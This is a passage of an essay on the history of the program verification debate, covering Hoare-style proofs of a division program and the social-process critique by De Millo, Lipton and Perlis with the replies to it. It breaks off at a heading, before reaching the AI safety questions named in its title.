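# The program verification controversy and what it shows about claims of provably safe AI

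## Proving a program correct, and what was claimed for it before 1977

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise and usually formal statement of what the program must do. Most programmers instead test a program by running it on some inputs, checking the results and fixing what went wrong. Tests cover only the inputs tried, whereas a proof covers every input the specification allows.

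From 1977 to the early 1990s, computer scientists and philosophers argued over whether anyone can prove a program correct, and what such a proof would be worth. The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis opened the dispute by arguing that mathematicians believe a proof because a community has read, tested and reused it, and that no community would do this for the long, dull proof of a program. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection, that mathematics cannot establish how a physical machine will behave. The question has returned in the 2020s because some AI researchers now propose AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The technique that started the argument is simple enough to show in full on a five-line program.

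### Division by repeated subtraction

The example comes from *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), by the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. The program divides one whole number by another using only subtraction and counting. The sign ":=" means "takes the value".

```
remainder := dividend
quotient := 0
while divisor ≤ remainder do
    remainder := remainder − divisor
    quotient := quotient + 1
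```

A specification for this program has two parts. The precondition, which must hold before the program starts, is that the dividend and the divisor are whole numbers and neither is negative. The postcondition, which must hold when the program stops, is that the dividend equals quotient × divisor + remainder, and that the remainder is at least 0 and smaller than the divisor.

The loop is the hard part. The number of passes depends on the inputs, and there are infinitely many inputs, so nobody can follow every run. Verifiers get round this with a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and that every pass leaves true. Here the invariant is:

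dividend = quotient × divisor + remainder, and the remainder is not negative.

The invariant holds at the start, since the quotient is 0 and the remainder equals the dividend. If it holds at the beginning of a pass, it also holds at the end. The pass subtracts the divisor from the remainder and adds 1 to the quotient, so the right-hand side becomes (quotient + 1) × divisor + (remainder − divisor), which equals the old total because the added and subtracted divisors cancel. The remainder also cannot fall below zero, because the program makes a pass only when the divisor is no bigger than the remainder. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of passes. The loop stops when the remainder is smaller than the divisor, and that fact together with the invariant gives the postcondition.

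For 17 divided by 5 the run looks like this:

| Passes made | Quotient | Remainder | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 = 0 × 5 + 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 = 1 × 5 + 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 = 2 × 5 + 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 |

Since 2 is smaller than 5, the program halts with quotient 3 and remainder 2. The run illustrates the proof but adds nothing to it, because the algebra does not use the values 17 or 5.

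Hoare also wrote the argument out as a formal proof of twelve numbered lines, with each step justified by a fixed rule. He called such proofs "excessively tedious", but a machine can do the tedious work. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. It checks the steps by comparing patterns of symbols, without using what the symbols mean. A formal proof that passes is called a machine-checked proof.

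### When the divisor is zero

The precondition allows a divisor of 0. To divide 17 by 0, the program makes a first pass because 0 is less than 17. Each pass subtracts 0 from the remainder and adds 1 to the quotient, so the remainder stays at 17 and the program never halts.

The proof is still valid. The invariant is now 17 = quotient × 0 + 17, which is true on every pass, and no step of the proof relied on a divisor greater than zero. The proof established only that if the program halts, its answer is right. This property is called partial correctness. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) defines it to mean that every run that starts from the precondition and halts ends in a state that satisfies the postcondition. A program that loops forever is therefore partially correct with respect to any specification. Total correctness also requires that every run that starts from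 the precondition halts.

Proving total correctness for division requires a precondition that the divisor is greater than 0 and a termination function, which is a whole-number quantity that never goes below zero and shrinks on every pass through the loop. Apt and Olderog use the remainder. Because the divisor is at least 1, each pass reduces the remainder by at least 1, so if the remainder starts at 17, the loop runs at most 17 times.

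Hoare knew about the gap. He wrote that his rules "give no basis for a proof that a program successfully terminates", and he described his theorem about division as a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) proved a faster division program correct. He listed a positive divisor among his assumptions from the start, because his argument that the loops end depends on it. A program can therefore be truthfully described as "proved correct" and still hang, so anyone who hears the phrase has to ask which property was proved.

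### From Turing to Hoare

The method is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. Alan Turing presented it in Cambridge on 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer, according to the Turing Archive's entry *AMT/B/8*. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces the text. Turing started from a sum of five four-digit numbers. Someone who sees only the grand total has to check everything at one sitting, because of the carries, but someone who also sees each column's total can check the columns one at a time. Turing wanted programmers to help checkers in the same way, by writing down assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points. His own example computed factorials by repeated addition, with one loop inside another, and he showed that it halts by identifying a number that falls at every step.

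John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who created the programming language Lisp, recalled in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) that John von Neumann had proved a small program correct by the same method. McCarthy's own *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* (1962, reissued 1996) treats programs as functions that call themselves and gives a rule for proving two of them equal. Two functions agree on a set of inputs if both satisfy the same defining equation and computing by that equation halts for every input in the set.

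In *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), Robert Floyd attached a logical formula to each arrow of a flowchart. Each box then needed a small proof that if the formula on the way in is true when control enters, the formula on the way out is true when control leaves. By induction on the number of steps, if the formula at the chart's entrance is true at the start, the formula at its exit is true whenever control gets there. Floyd saw that this might be automated. The programmer would label the entrances and one arrow in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the remaining formulas and attempt the proofs. He credited the basic idea to Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis. Ten years later, Perlis and two co-authors attacked program verification as a whole.

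Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text. He wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if P holds before program Q starts, R will hold when Q finishes, and he gave each construct of a small language its own rule. The rule for assignment works backwards from the condition that should hold afterwards. Replacing "remainder" with "remainder − divisor" throughout that condition gives what must hold before "remainder := remainder − divisor". His rule for loops is the invariant argument in general form. Apt and Olderog attribute the influence of Hoare's version mainly to the way it tied rules to syntax, which let later researchers extend it to almost any type of program.

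### What a program proof covers

Several layers lie between somebody's wish and a machine that fulfils it, and each can fail on its own.

| Layer | A failure in the division example | Does a program proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: what people want, before anyone has formalised it | Someone with 17 eggs and boxes of 5 wants to know how many boxes to buy. The program answers 3; the buyer needs 4. | No |
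| Specification | The author forgets to demand a remainder smaller than the divisor. A program that sets the quotient to 0 and stops now qualifies. | No, the proof takes the specification as given |
| Program text | The programmer types "<" for "≤", and 15 divided by 5 comes out as 2 remainder 5. | Yes |
| Compiler, which translates the text into machine instructions | The compiler mistranslates the loop test. | Only if someone proves the compiler correct too |
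| Hardware | The quotient outgrows the largest number the machine can hold, or a chip fails. | A further proof can cover the design, but not a broken chip |
| Surroundings: people, sensors, other machines | A clerk enters 71 for 17. | No, except as an assumption |

The proof shows that the program text meets the specification. It relies on a trusted base, which consists of the compiler, the hardware, the proof checker if there is one, and any assumptions the prover has stated. McCarthy gave much the same list in 1989 and added the manual, which may misdescribe the machine. He also addressed the worry about a regress, in which every checker needs another checker to verify it. He replied that a checker is a single program, so it is worth a great deal of human scrutiny, and that it can also be used to check proofs about itself. He granted that "in principle, this isn't conclusive", but argued,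 reasonably though without proof, that a bug in a checker is unlikely to take exactly the form that makes the checker pass itself.

Verifiers can shrink the trusted base by proving more layers, as Hoare proposed in 1969. If they also proved the compiler correct, described the circuits by axioms and proved those too, they could predict a program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Hoare's nine axioms for whole numbers hold for both the infinite set that mathematicians use and the finite sets inside computers, whether a machine handles an oversized result by abandoning the program, sticking at the maximum or wrapping round to zero. Anyone whose proof depends on one of those behaviours has to list it as a precondition. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, explained that he had wanted axioms strong enough for programmers to rely on and weak enough to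 suit very different machines. When people objected that real computers lack perfect arithmetic, Dijkstra similarly answered that one should state which properties the proof needs. His division proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic from 0 up to twice the dividend.

A program's surroundings are harder to treat mathematically. McCarthy's example was a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It receives requests to land, puts the aircraft in order and clears each one after the one before it has left the runway. The program's text and the rules of its language determine whether it issues the right clearances for the signals it receives, so that is a mathematical question. But a safe landing also depends on working sensors and radios, pilots who obey, and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system. McCarthy thought one could prove that the aircraft would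 land safely, but only within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft, and program verification would then face the same philosophical problems as any other applied mathematics.

He published none of this before the critics attacked, but the point was older. *The Present State of Mathematical Theory of Computation* (1973) begins by granting that verification may require knowledge of the world outside the computer. The optimism lay in its next claim, that for most programs all the desired properties are mathematical.

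### What the advocates promised

McCarthy wrote in 1962 that "It should be possible almost to eliminate debugging". By debugging he meant running a program on "cases one hopes are typical" until it seems to work, and he called that hope frequently vain. He thought programmers should instead prove that the program meets its specifications, and that "this proof should be checked by a computer program". He expected such proofs to become easier to write, because a computer will do far more work on each step than a human is willing to do, so the steps can be bigger. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements about programs have no proof in any given system, but McCarthy thought these would be sweeping statements that practical work seldom needs. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, McCarthy (1985) called it "a mathematical disgrace" that people debug programs at all.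 He argued that they would still make mistakes in their proofs, but that "a proof can be finally debugged".

Dijkstra made the case against testing. His university had bought a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs", but never their absence. The problem gets worse as programs grow. If a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly p to the power N, so a program with a thousand parts at 99.9 per cent each has a little over one chance in three of being correct. The multiplier argument is sound if the tester uses no knowledge of how the device works inside. It does not settle how much assurance engineers can get from their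 usual practice of combining well-chosen tests with some of that knowledge.

Hoare wrote that testing often took more than half the time spent on a project, and that an error in the wrong program might mean a lost spacecraft, a collapsed building or a world war. He argued that proofs would help with reliability, documentation and moving programs between machines, and that their practical advantages "will eventually outweigh the difficulties". His paper opens with a sweeping claim: "Computer programming is an exact science in that all the properties of a program ..."

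The words "in any given environment" make Hoare's claim look conditional, and the two sides later quarrelled over how to quote the sentence. On this reading, the consequences of running a program follow once axioms fix the behaviour of the language and the machine. The rest of the paper supports that reading, since Hoare made his proofs depend on an implementation that conforms to the axioms. But he also wrote that everything could be found out from "the text of the program itself", and someone who read only that sentence could take him to mean that the text alone determines what a computer will do. The text does not determine this even for the division program, because nothing in those five lines specifies what happens when the quotient exceeds the machine's largest number.

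Hoare and Dijkstra also acknowledged that the work was hard. Hoare expected program proving to be difficult "even for programmers of high caliber" and perhaps to suit only quite simple designs. Dijkstra spent more than a page proving a two-line search loop correct, then admitted that the "pomp and length" of the proof infuriated him. He did not dare suggest that programmers had a duty to supply such a proof for every loop they wrote.

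Schwartz (1977) estimated in *On Correct Program Technology* that there were between 400 and 700 papers on techniques for proving programs correct. The founding papers had dealt with factorials, division, searching and sorting. At the start of his notes, Dijkstra had warned against assuming that the same methods would work on a program a thousand times as large. He wrote that things that differ by a factor of a hundred or more are "utterly incomparable".

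## The argument that proofs are social processes, 1977 to 1979

Dijkstra worried about size but went on proving programs. Three other computer scientists, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, concluded that program verification would fail. They presented *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* at a conference on programming languages in Los Angeles in January 1977. In 1979 they published a longer and harsher version under the same title in *Communications of the ACM*, the flagship magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They had first submitted it in April 1977, according to an editors' note in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of readers' letters with a response from the three.

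De Millo, Lipton and Perlis took verification to aim at dramatically increasing people's confidence that a piece of software works. They argued that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem through a social process, and that because verifiers can have no comparable process, "program verification is bound to fail". The paper's title refers only to this argument, but the 1979 text contains six others. Machine-checked proofs would resolve some of these arguments but not others, so it helps to consider them separately.

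| Argument | In the 1977 version? | Does it hold even if a machine checks every step? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians believe a proof after they have read, retold and reused it, and nobody will do this for program proofs | Yes | Not as an argument about correctness |
| The step from requirement to specification is informal | Yes | Yes |
| A match between program and specification means little if people altered each to fit the other | No | Yes |
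| Proofs of small algorithms do not add up to proofs of production systems | Briefly | Partly: people still have to write the specifications and find the proofs |
| A changed program needs a fresh proof | No | Partly: a machine can repeat the check, but someone may have to repair the proof |
| Formal proofs are too long for full automation | Yes | This is a reason to doubt that machines can do the work at all |
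| Belief in a proof leads designers to drop safeguards | No | Yes |

### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

On this account a proof is a message. A mathematician who finds one first tells friends. If they find it dull or implausible, he thinks again. If they like it, he circulates a draft and then submits it to a journal. If the referees approve, it reaches a wider audience. Readers who believe the result put it in their own terms, look for other proofs, generalise it and use it in their own work. Gauss found at least six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem in number theory, and by 1979 mathematicians had more than fifty. When Paul Cohen used a new technique called forcing to prove a theorem of set theory in 1964, hardly anyone understood him. Others then restated forcing in algebraic terms and generalised it, and within about a decade graduate students were routinely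 learning it.

De Millo and colleagues cite the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everybody ignores. Readers take up the ones that are simple to state and pleasant to think about. After enough retelling and use, the community regards a theorem as true, meaning that someone could in principle derive it by formal logic, though for almost all theorems nobody ever does.

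DeMillo and colleagues cite famous mistakes as evidence that a proof alone does little to establish a theorem. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. In the conference version of their paper, they also wrote that several well-known mathematicians had since rediscovered the same faulty proof and convinced their colleagues with it.

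The other main case concerns two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that describes the ways of mapping spheres into a space. Both proofs relied on long calculations. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had good reason to look for an error in the other's, but neither found one. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese went back to reconsider their proof. According to the 1977 version, the experience unsettled one of the Americans so much that he gave up mathematics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not name the mathematicians. They probably had in mind a dispute over whether a certain element in the homotopy groups of spheres is zero. The Japanese mathematicians Oka and Toda claimed to have proved one answer, and Adams (2010) proved the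 opposite in *Localisation and Completion*, the notes of a course given in Chicago in 1973.

De Millo and colleagues concluded that other mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors. Both stories also count against that conclusion, because Kempe's readers missed the flaw for eleven years, and hostile experts in the homotopy case failed to find an error that had to be in one of the two proofs. De Millo and colleagues also took the homotopy case to show that a proof made entirely of calculations may be wrong, which is certainly true when people do the calculating. The same case could be a reason to give such calculations to a machine.

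De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that people don't discuss program proofs with colleagues, even informally. The proof of even a small program, they said, can run to dozens of pages without an idea anybody would want to repeat. They gave as an example a statement that arises in verifying a fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm for splitting a signal into frequencies. It has five numbered conditions and four numbered conclusions, nearly all in symbols. They concluded that since nobody will read such proofs, nobody will restate or generalise them, and one must believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

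This is right that the proofs are dull, but whether that matters depends on what a proof is for. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, note that a traditional proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why. They suggest leaving certification to computers and explanation to people. Lipton (2019), looking back at the original paper in *A Polemical Overreach?*, emphasized explanation almost exclusively and wrote that a proof has to extend our understanding of why something is true. That is hard to dispute as a description of good mathematics, but it is a weak reason to reject program proofs. Someone who runs Hoare's division program wants the right quotient, and a proof that the program gives it would be worth having even if it taught nobody anything about arithmetic.

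### Two analogies

De Millo and colleagues agreed with the verifiers that programming resembles mathematics. They thought the verifiers had matched up the wrong parts.

| Mathematics | Programming, in the analogy they attributed to verifiers | Programming, in their own analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Program | Specification |
| Proof | Verification | Program |
| Imaginary formal demonstration | (no counterpart) | Verification |

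The division example fits both analogies. In the one attributed to verifiers, the five-line program corresponds to the theorem, and the argument from the loop invariant is its proof. In the rival analogy, the theorem is that any whole number can be divided by any positive one to leave a remainder smaller than the divisor. The program is the proof, because it shows how to find the quotient and the remainder. The invariant argument then corresponds to the complete formal derivation that mathematicians assume exists but hardly ever write down. On this analogy, if mathematicians do well without that derivation, programmers should be able to do without the invariant argument.

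Asperti and colleagues point out that the three gave no source for the verifiers' analogy, and doubt that anyone in the field would have been comfortable with it. They also note that logicians already had a precise version of the rival analogy in the Curry–Howard correspondence, where a theorem corresponds to a type (a description of the data a program accepts and returns) and a proof corresponds to a program of that type. A draft by William Howard had circulated since 1969. Checking a proof then amounts to type checking, a routine job for a computer. The three meant their analogy to show that verification is superfluous, but a slightly different form of it was guiding research on how to automate verification.

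The rival analogy also creates a problem for the three who proposed it. If programs correspond to proofs, and proofs earn belief by interesting their readers, programs must interest readers too. In their response to the letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, the three described the code of a typical business package as valuable but "very boring". By their own standard, such a program is a proof that nobody wants to read. People might still come to trust it by using it, as engineers trust equations when the bridges stand up, but that process is much more limited than the one they admired in mathematics.

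### Whether a machine could take the reader's place

The argument about readers is no longer convincing if a machine can check proofs reliably. De Millo and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that fully automatic verification was out of the question. They relied on theorems about the length of formal proofs. The logician Albert Meyer had illustrated one such result by imagining a computer that decides the truth of formulas of at most a thousand bits in a simple mathematical theory. Even with proton-sized components and infinitely thin wires, the computer would fill the observable universe. De Millo and colleagues also quoted doubts from verification researchers. Ralph London spoke of an "out-to-lunch" system that could produce proofs unsupervised, but did not expect anyone to build one that worked reasonably reliably. Another group had given up on automation for the time being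 and proposed that teams of "grunt mathematicians" check proofs by hand.

Meyer's computer has to decide every formula up to the given length, including the hardest. As W. D. Maurer objected in one of the letters, the result does not show that ordinary programs produce formulas anywhere near that hard. De Millo and colleagues had themselves given a reason to doubt that they do. They complained that verifications were shallow, and accepted the description of them as very long chains of substitutions to be checked with simple algebra, which is work a machine does well. It is hard to maintain that program proofs are both too trivial to interest a mathematician and too hard for a computer.

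Finding a proof is also a different task from checking one. Floyd had proposed that a person supply the loop invariant and leave the rest to the computer. In the 1977 version, DeMillo and colleagues wrote that such a partnership "does not help at all", because the human prover still makes mistakes that never go through the social process. But if the person supplies a false invariant, the checker rejects the proof. The mistakes that do get through are in the specification, and those are a separate issue.

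The length estimates are also less of an obstacle than they seem. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis reported one theoretician's guess that a formal proof of a conjecture by Ramanujan would take about two thousand pages if it could assume set theory and elementary analysis, and would be almost inconceivably long from first principles. Asperti and colleagues reply that a checker need not start from first principles each time, because a proof can cite theorems that the machine has already checked.

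De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that anyone who trusted the checker would have to do so blindly. McCarthy's reply to the regress of checkers also applies here, because a community can read, attack and reuse one checker even if it never reads the thousands of proofs checked with it. The social process they described would still be needed, but only for a single program that many people have a reason to care about.

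### The specification

What De Millo and colleagues called a "fundamental logical objection" applies even when a proof checker is used. Someone has to turn an informal requirement into a formal specification, and that step cannot be a formal proof because the requirement is informal. If the specification doesn't match the requirement, a proof checker cannot detect the mistake.

The 1977 version treats this as the stronger of two observations about formalising a program's purpose. By 1979 the three were oddly hesitant about it. They wrote that, as "antiformalists", they would not object to verification on these grounds, and only wondered how verifiers fitted an informal step into a formal view of the subject. They undersold the point, which holds however short the proof is and whoever or whatever checks it. Maurer conceded it outright in his letter, and Lipton was still asking in 2019 who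 proves that the specification is correct.

The step is harder when the specification is large. Their extreme case was the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 rates of pay, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. They added that nobody can write a specification for some useful code. Their example was Reverse Cuthill–McKee, a method of reordering the equations in a large system so that a computer can solve them with less computation. Engineers knew from experience that it worked better than the plain Cuthill–McKee method for years before anyone could explain why. They claimed that every program using it was unverifiable in the meantime. This overstates the case, because only the method's performance was unexplained. A verifier could still have proved that the method only reorders the equations and therefore leaves the solution unchanged.

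A related objection, new in 1979, is that a match between program and specification is informative only if people derived the two independently. In practice, a programmer whose program fails may consult the specification while changing the program, or may change the specification to suit what the program does. In the division program with the mistyped "<", for example, the proof fails because the remainder can equal the divisor. The programmer can correct the symbol, but he can also relax the specification to allow a remainder equal to the divisor. The proof then succeeds, although the program is still wrong.

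De Millo and colleagues made this a condition on the value of any verification, which is too strong. Correcting the program to fit the specification does no harm and is the main reason to attempt a proof. The danger is editing the specification until the proof succeeds. Readers can guard against that by judging the final specification on its merits, but only if it is short enough to judge. De Millo and colleagues wrote that specifications for real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves.

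### Large programs and changed programs

They found only one defence of verification at all attractive, the claim that it would scale up. According to this argument, verifiers had begun with small algorithms such as GCD, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and would move on to harder ones. Since large systems consist of algorithms, the proof of a large system would be the sum of the proofs of its parts.

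De Millo and colleagues accepted that algorithms could be proved correct. Mathematicians had been doing this, and reading each other's proofs, since long before computers. But De Millo and colleagues did not think the method would extend to production software, because they did not think such software consisted of algorithms. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in a real system was user interfaces and error messages. The specification of the greatest common divisor is concise and has been stable for centuries, whereas the specification of a billing system is immense and may change daily. They called these differences in kind, and compared the verifiers to someone who thinks babysitting a sleeping child for an hour scales up to raising a family of ten.

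A story in the 1977 version makes the point better than the comparison does. Jim Morris had helped invent a fast method of searching text, and put it into Berkeley's text editor along with a proof. A systems programmer who did not understand the method later replaced it with a much slower one. DeMillo and colleagues inferred that a straightforward routine that the programmer believes he understands will always displace a clever one that somebody has proved correct. One anecdote cannot support "always", but it shows that a proof protects a program only as long as the people who maintain the program understand the code that was proved.

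De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made a social and a technical argument about scale. The social argument is that no community will form around the proofs of large systems, because nobody gains anything from reading someone else's. A proof checker removes the need for that community. The technical argument is that proofs of parts do not combine into a proof of the whole, which the three supported with comparisons but did not demonstrate. Hoare's rules were designed to let proofs combine. Whoever uses a verified piece of program needs only its precondition and postcondition. Whether people could write those conditions for every part of a large system, and afford the work, was an open practical question. The sceptics' best evidence was the three's observation that, after a decade of research, nobody had verified a single working system, not even one in the business language Cobol that printed real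 cheques. Other people thought the stakes in air traffic control or missiles might justify the expense, but the three wrote that high stakes did not alter "the basic impossibility" of verifying any system large and flexible enough for a real task.

De Millo and colleagues based their argument about change on the observation that programs are discontinuous. A bridge with one slightly weaker bolt is nearly as strong as before, but changing one character can wreck a program, and a large change may have no visible effect. They concluded that there was no reason to expect a proof of one program to apply to another, even if the two differed by a single line. A researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important piece of software, only for its owners to modify it.

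A small change to a program can greatly change its behaviour without greatly changing its proof. With "<" in place of "≤", the invariant of the division program still holds on every pass. Only the last step of the proof fails, at the point where the program is now wrong. One might hope that errors in larger, well-structured programs would also affect only a small part of the proof. The amount of work involved is still a concern, because somebody has to maintain the proof for as long as the program is in use, and a machine that can recheck it in seconds can't necessarily repair it.

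### "VERIFIED"

De Millo and colleagues then imagined that someone did build an automatic verifier and that programmers trusted it. In their example, a programmer submits a 300-line input/output package and returns several hours later to find a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". They argued that he would then know his program was provably correct, but not how dependable or safe it was, within what limits it would work, or what it would do outside them.

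They were partly right about the limits. A programmer who reads the precondition does know where the guarantee stops, but the proof doesn't show what happens beyond that point. For example, the proof of the division program doesn't show what the program does when the divisor is zero.

They then dismissed the scene as a fantasy. They argued that the real message would be "NOT VERIFIED", and would still be so after each correction, because any human artefact of sufficient size and complexity is imperfect. They presented this prediction as a deduction, but a programmer can use each failed attempt to remove a fault, and the program can pass without being perfect, as long as it meets its specification.

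De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also argued that trust in proofs can make failures worse even if the proofs contain no errors. When people begin to feel that a structure is provably right, they tend to remove the redundancy they built in while they were unsure of it. If it then fails, it fails massively. The three called this the Titanic effect and stated as a law that the severity of a failure is proportional to the designer's belief that it cannot happen.

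De Millo and colleagues used the example of Euclid, a programming language intended for programs that people would verify. In *Notes on the Design of Euclid* (1977), Popek, Horning and colleagues had explained that the language made no special provision for exception handling, code that takes over when something goes wrong during a run. They expected every Euclid program to be verified, and wrote that "Run-time software errors should not occur in verified programs". De Millo and colleagues stopped quoting there and added, "Shades of the ship that shouldn't be sunk."

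In the rest of the original sentence, Popek and colleagues said that they knew of no efficient general way for software to recover from unforeseen hardware failures, and that most proposals for exception handling would make the language considerably more complicated. To aid testing, they also let programmers switch on checks that stop a running program when an assertion is false. And they admitted that relying so heavily on verification had "an obvious pitfall": if a compiler departed from the formal definition of the language, programs proved correct could still fail. They were therefore less complacent than the shortened quotation suggests. But the first reason they gave for leaving out a safeguard was that proofs would make it unnecessary, which is the habit of mind that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were describing.

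The example is weak evidence for a law. It is one decision about one language, in which nobody had yet written a sizeable program, and no verified system had failed disastrously. But the mechanism is plausible, and better proofs would make the problem worse because designers would have more reason to trust them.

### Engineering as the alternative

In both versions the three presented engineering as the better model. Nobody can prove by logic that a bridge will stand. Engineers estimate the load at which a structure will fail, design it so that this load is well above any they expect, and reuse designs that have worked before. When they call something reliable, they never mean it is perfect.

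The two versions differ on whether verification has a role. In 1977 DeMillo and colleagues thought that proofs of software "may yet succeed" in combination with engineering techniques, and they suggested two ways to expose the proofs to the social process. Programmers could build libraries of general components, so that belief in one component would carry over to every program that used it. Verifiers could also write proofs at a higher level than the program text, so that others would find ideas worth borrowing. The 1979 text drops the higher-level proofs and keeps the general components, but recommends them as a way to make programs reliable rather than to help verification succeed.

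The requests De Millo and colleagues made in 1979 were nevertheless modest compared with their predictions. They wanted language designers to stop putting ease of verification first, and teachers to keep verification out of introductory programming courses. If their reasoning convinced no one and others still wanted to pursue verification, they wrote, "so be it", provided it did not become the only line of research.

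## The first replies, 1977 to 1980

Dijkstra wrote the first published reply, *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, a review of the 1977 conference version, which he called "a very ugly paper". Dijkstra photocopied such reports himself and mailed each to about twenty people, according to Apt's *Edsger Dijkstra* (2020). In April 1978 the newsletter *Software Engineering Notes* printed the review alongside a response from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. The dispute continued there with letters in July and an article by David Parnas in October, according to dblp's contents list, *ACM SIGSOFT Software Engineering Notes, Volume 3*.

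The longer version reached a much wider readership in May 1979, and that November *Communications of the ACM* printed eleven letters about it under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Nine of the writers were broadly sympathetic. One, a manager, wrote that the paper was the first article he had enjoyed in the magazine since joining the ACM in 1973. Only Leslie Lamport, of the research institute SRI International, and W. D. Maurer, of George Washington University, defended verification. The paper also reached mathematicians in 1980, when *The Mathematical Intelligencer* reprinted it.

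Dijkstra, Maurer and Lamport had all replied in print by the end of 1979. Yet in a 2010 letter to Communications of the ACM, titled *Too Much Debate?*, DeMillo and Lipton recalled that verification researchers had met them with "stony silence". They said the verification literature had hardly cited their paper from 1979 to 1990, and their description may be fair for those research papers.

### Proofs short enough to read

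Dijkstra agreed with the paper that mathematics depends on communication between mathematicians and that long formal proofs are unconvincing, but he denied that program proofs had to be long. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had suggested that each line of program needs an average of 66 lines of formal proof, which he called a caricature. In his view, they had made program proofs unfit for communication simply by describing them as long, ugly and boring. Researchers were in fact exchanging methods for proving programs correct more elegantly.

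He anticipated Maurer's objection about Meyer's universe-sized computer, and added that most mathematical theories contain simple statements that nobody can prove at all. This does not trouble mathematicians, because their job is to find the theorems that have concise proofs.

Dijkstra's point about communication is weaker, because researchers can exchange methods enthusiastically without anyone reading the proof of a particular billing system. A story in Maurer's letter has the same weakness. A colleague could not work out why a short sorting program always halts. The program compares neighbouring numbers in a list of 100. If they are in order, it moves forward one place. Otherwise it swaps them and moves back one place, or forward if it is already at the start. The position cannot serve as the termination function, the quantity that has to shrink on every pass, because it goes up and down.

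Maurer was a mile down the motorway when he saw that he should count every out-of-order pair in the list, not only neighbouring pairs. Let U be that count and I the current position. The quantity 2U − I + 99 is never negative while the loop runs. A step forward without a swap reduces it by 1. A swap followed by a step back reduces both U and I by 1, so the quantity also falls by 1. A swap at the start of the list reduces it by 3. Maurer drove back to tell his colleague, and cited the episode as evidence that people do discuss program proofs.

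De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer had proved their point. He had kept thinking about the program because it was "compact and clean and interesting", and they had never denied that people read proofs of algorithms. They asked whether he would give the same thought to a report writer buried in a Cobol accounting package. Dijkstra's own method of developing programs together with their proofs, so that readers could follow both, faced a similar difficulty. Apt reports that researchers mostly used it for small programs and that it "never really caught on".

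### Proofs that nobody has to read

Maurer also argued that people don't need to read fully formal proofs, interesting or not. He agreed that they cannot really read them, but compared verifiers with compilers. Programmers had once translated their programs into machine instructions by hand. When compilers took over, some people objected that a machine was doing a fascinating human job without humour, and that the code it produced was too long. By 1979 programmers trusted compilers and nobody read their output. Maurer hoped programmers would come to trust verifiers to show that programs were correct.

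On this view, it does not matter that a proof is dull, because a machine checks it. People still have to do the part that requires thought, which is working out informally why the program is correct and giving the verifier the assertions it needs. For machine-language programs, these assertions usually took up at least as much space as the program itself. A mistake in them wastes time but does not produce a false proof.

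Maurer used figures to answer the claim that formal proofs are too long to check. *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead derived elementary mathematics from logic, has 1,907 pages. A computer could check it in under two hours, assuming 35 lines a page, 100,000 computer instructions a line and a million instructions a second. He estimated that formalising an ordinary proof makes it ten or a hundred times longer, provided the formal version can cite known theorems. For example, a textbook proof in algebra that filled a short paragraph had become 63 formal steps. The figures do not include the time people would need to put the proofs into a form that a machine can read.

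John McCarthy, at Stanford, proposed the same division of labour in a 1978 memo, *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education*. He wanted a computer to check every proof and to generate as much of it as possible. He admitted that nobody could yet do this for large practical programs, but thought students were ready to start. His plan would have required them to verify programs in examinations and in some programming courses, whereas the three wanted to keep verification out of introductory teaching. Maurer agreed with the three on this, and wrote that in eight years of teaching verification he had never taught it to beginners.

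The obvious objection is that someone has to trust the verifier. In another letter, Harvey Abramson imagined an automatic verifier for the language Euclid, written in Euclid and applied to itself. He asked whether anyone would believe the verifier if it printed "Verified", and why. De Millo and colleagues called the point "technically correct" but did not think it made verification meaningless.

They did not respond to the comparison with compilers, although it has a weakness they could have pointed out. People trust a compiler partly because its mistakes tend to show up when a mistranslated program misbehaves, as it often does. If a verifier wrongly accepts a proof, the mistake may go unnoticed unless the program fails, and even then people may not trace the failure to the verifier. Trust in a verifier therefore has to come more from the kind of scrutiny McCarthy recommended and less from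 everyday use.

### The specification still needs a reader

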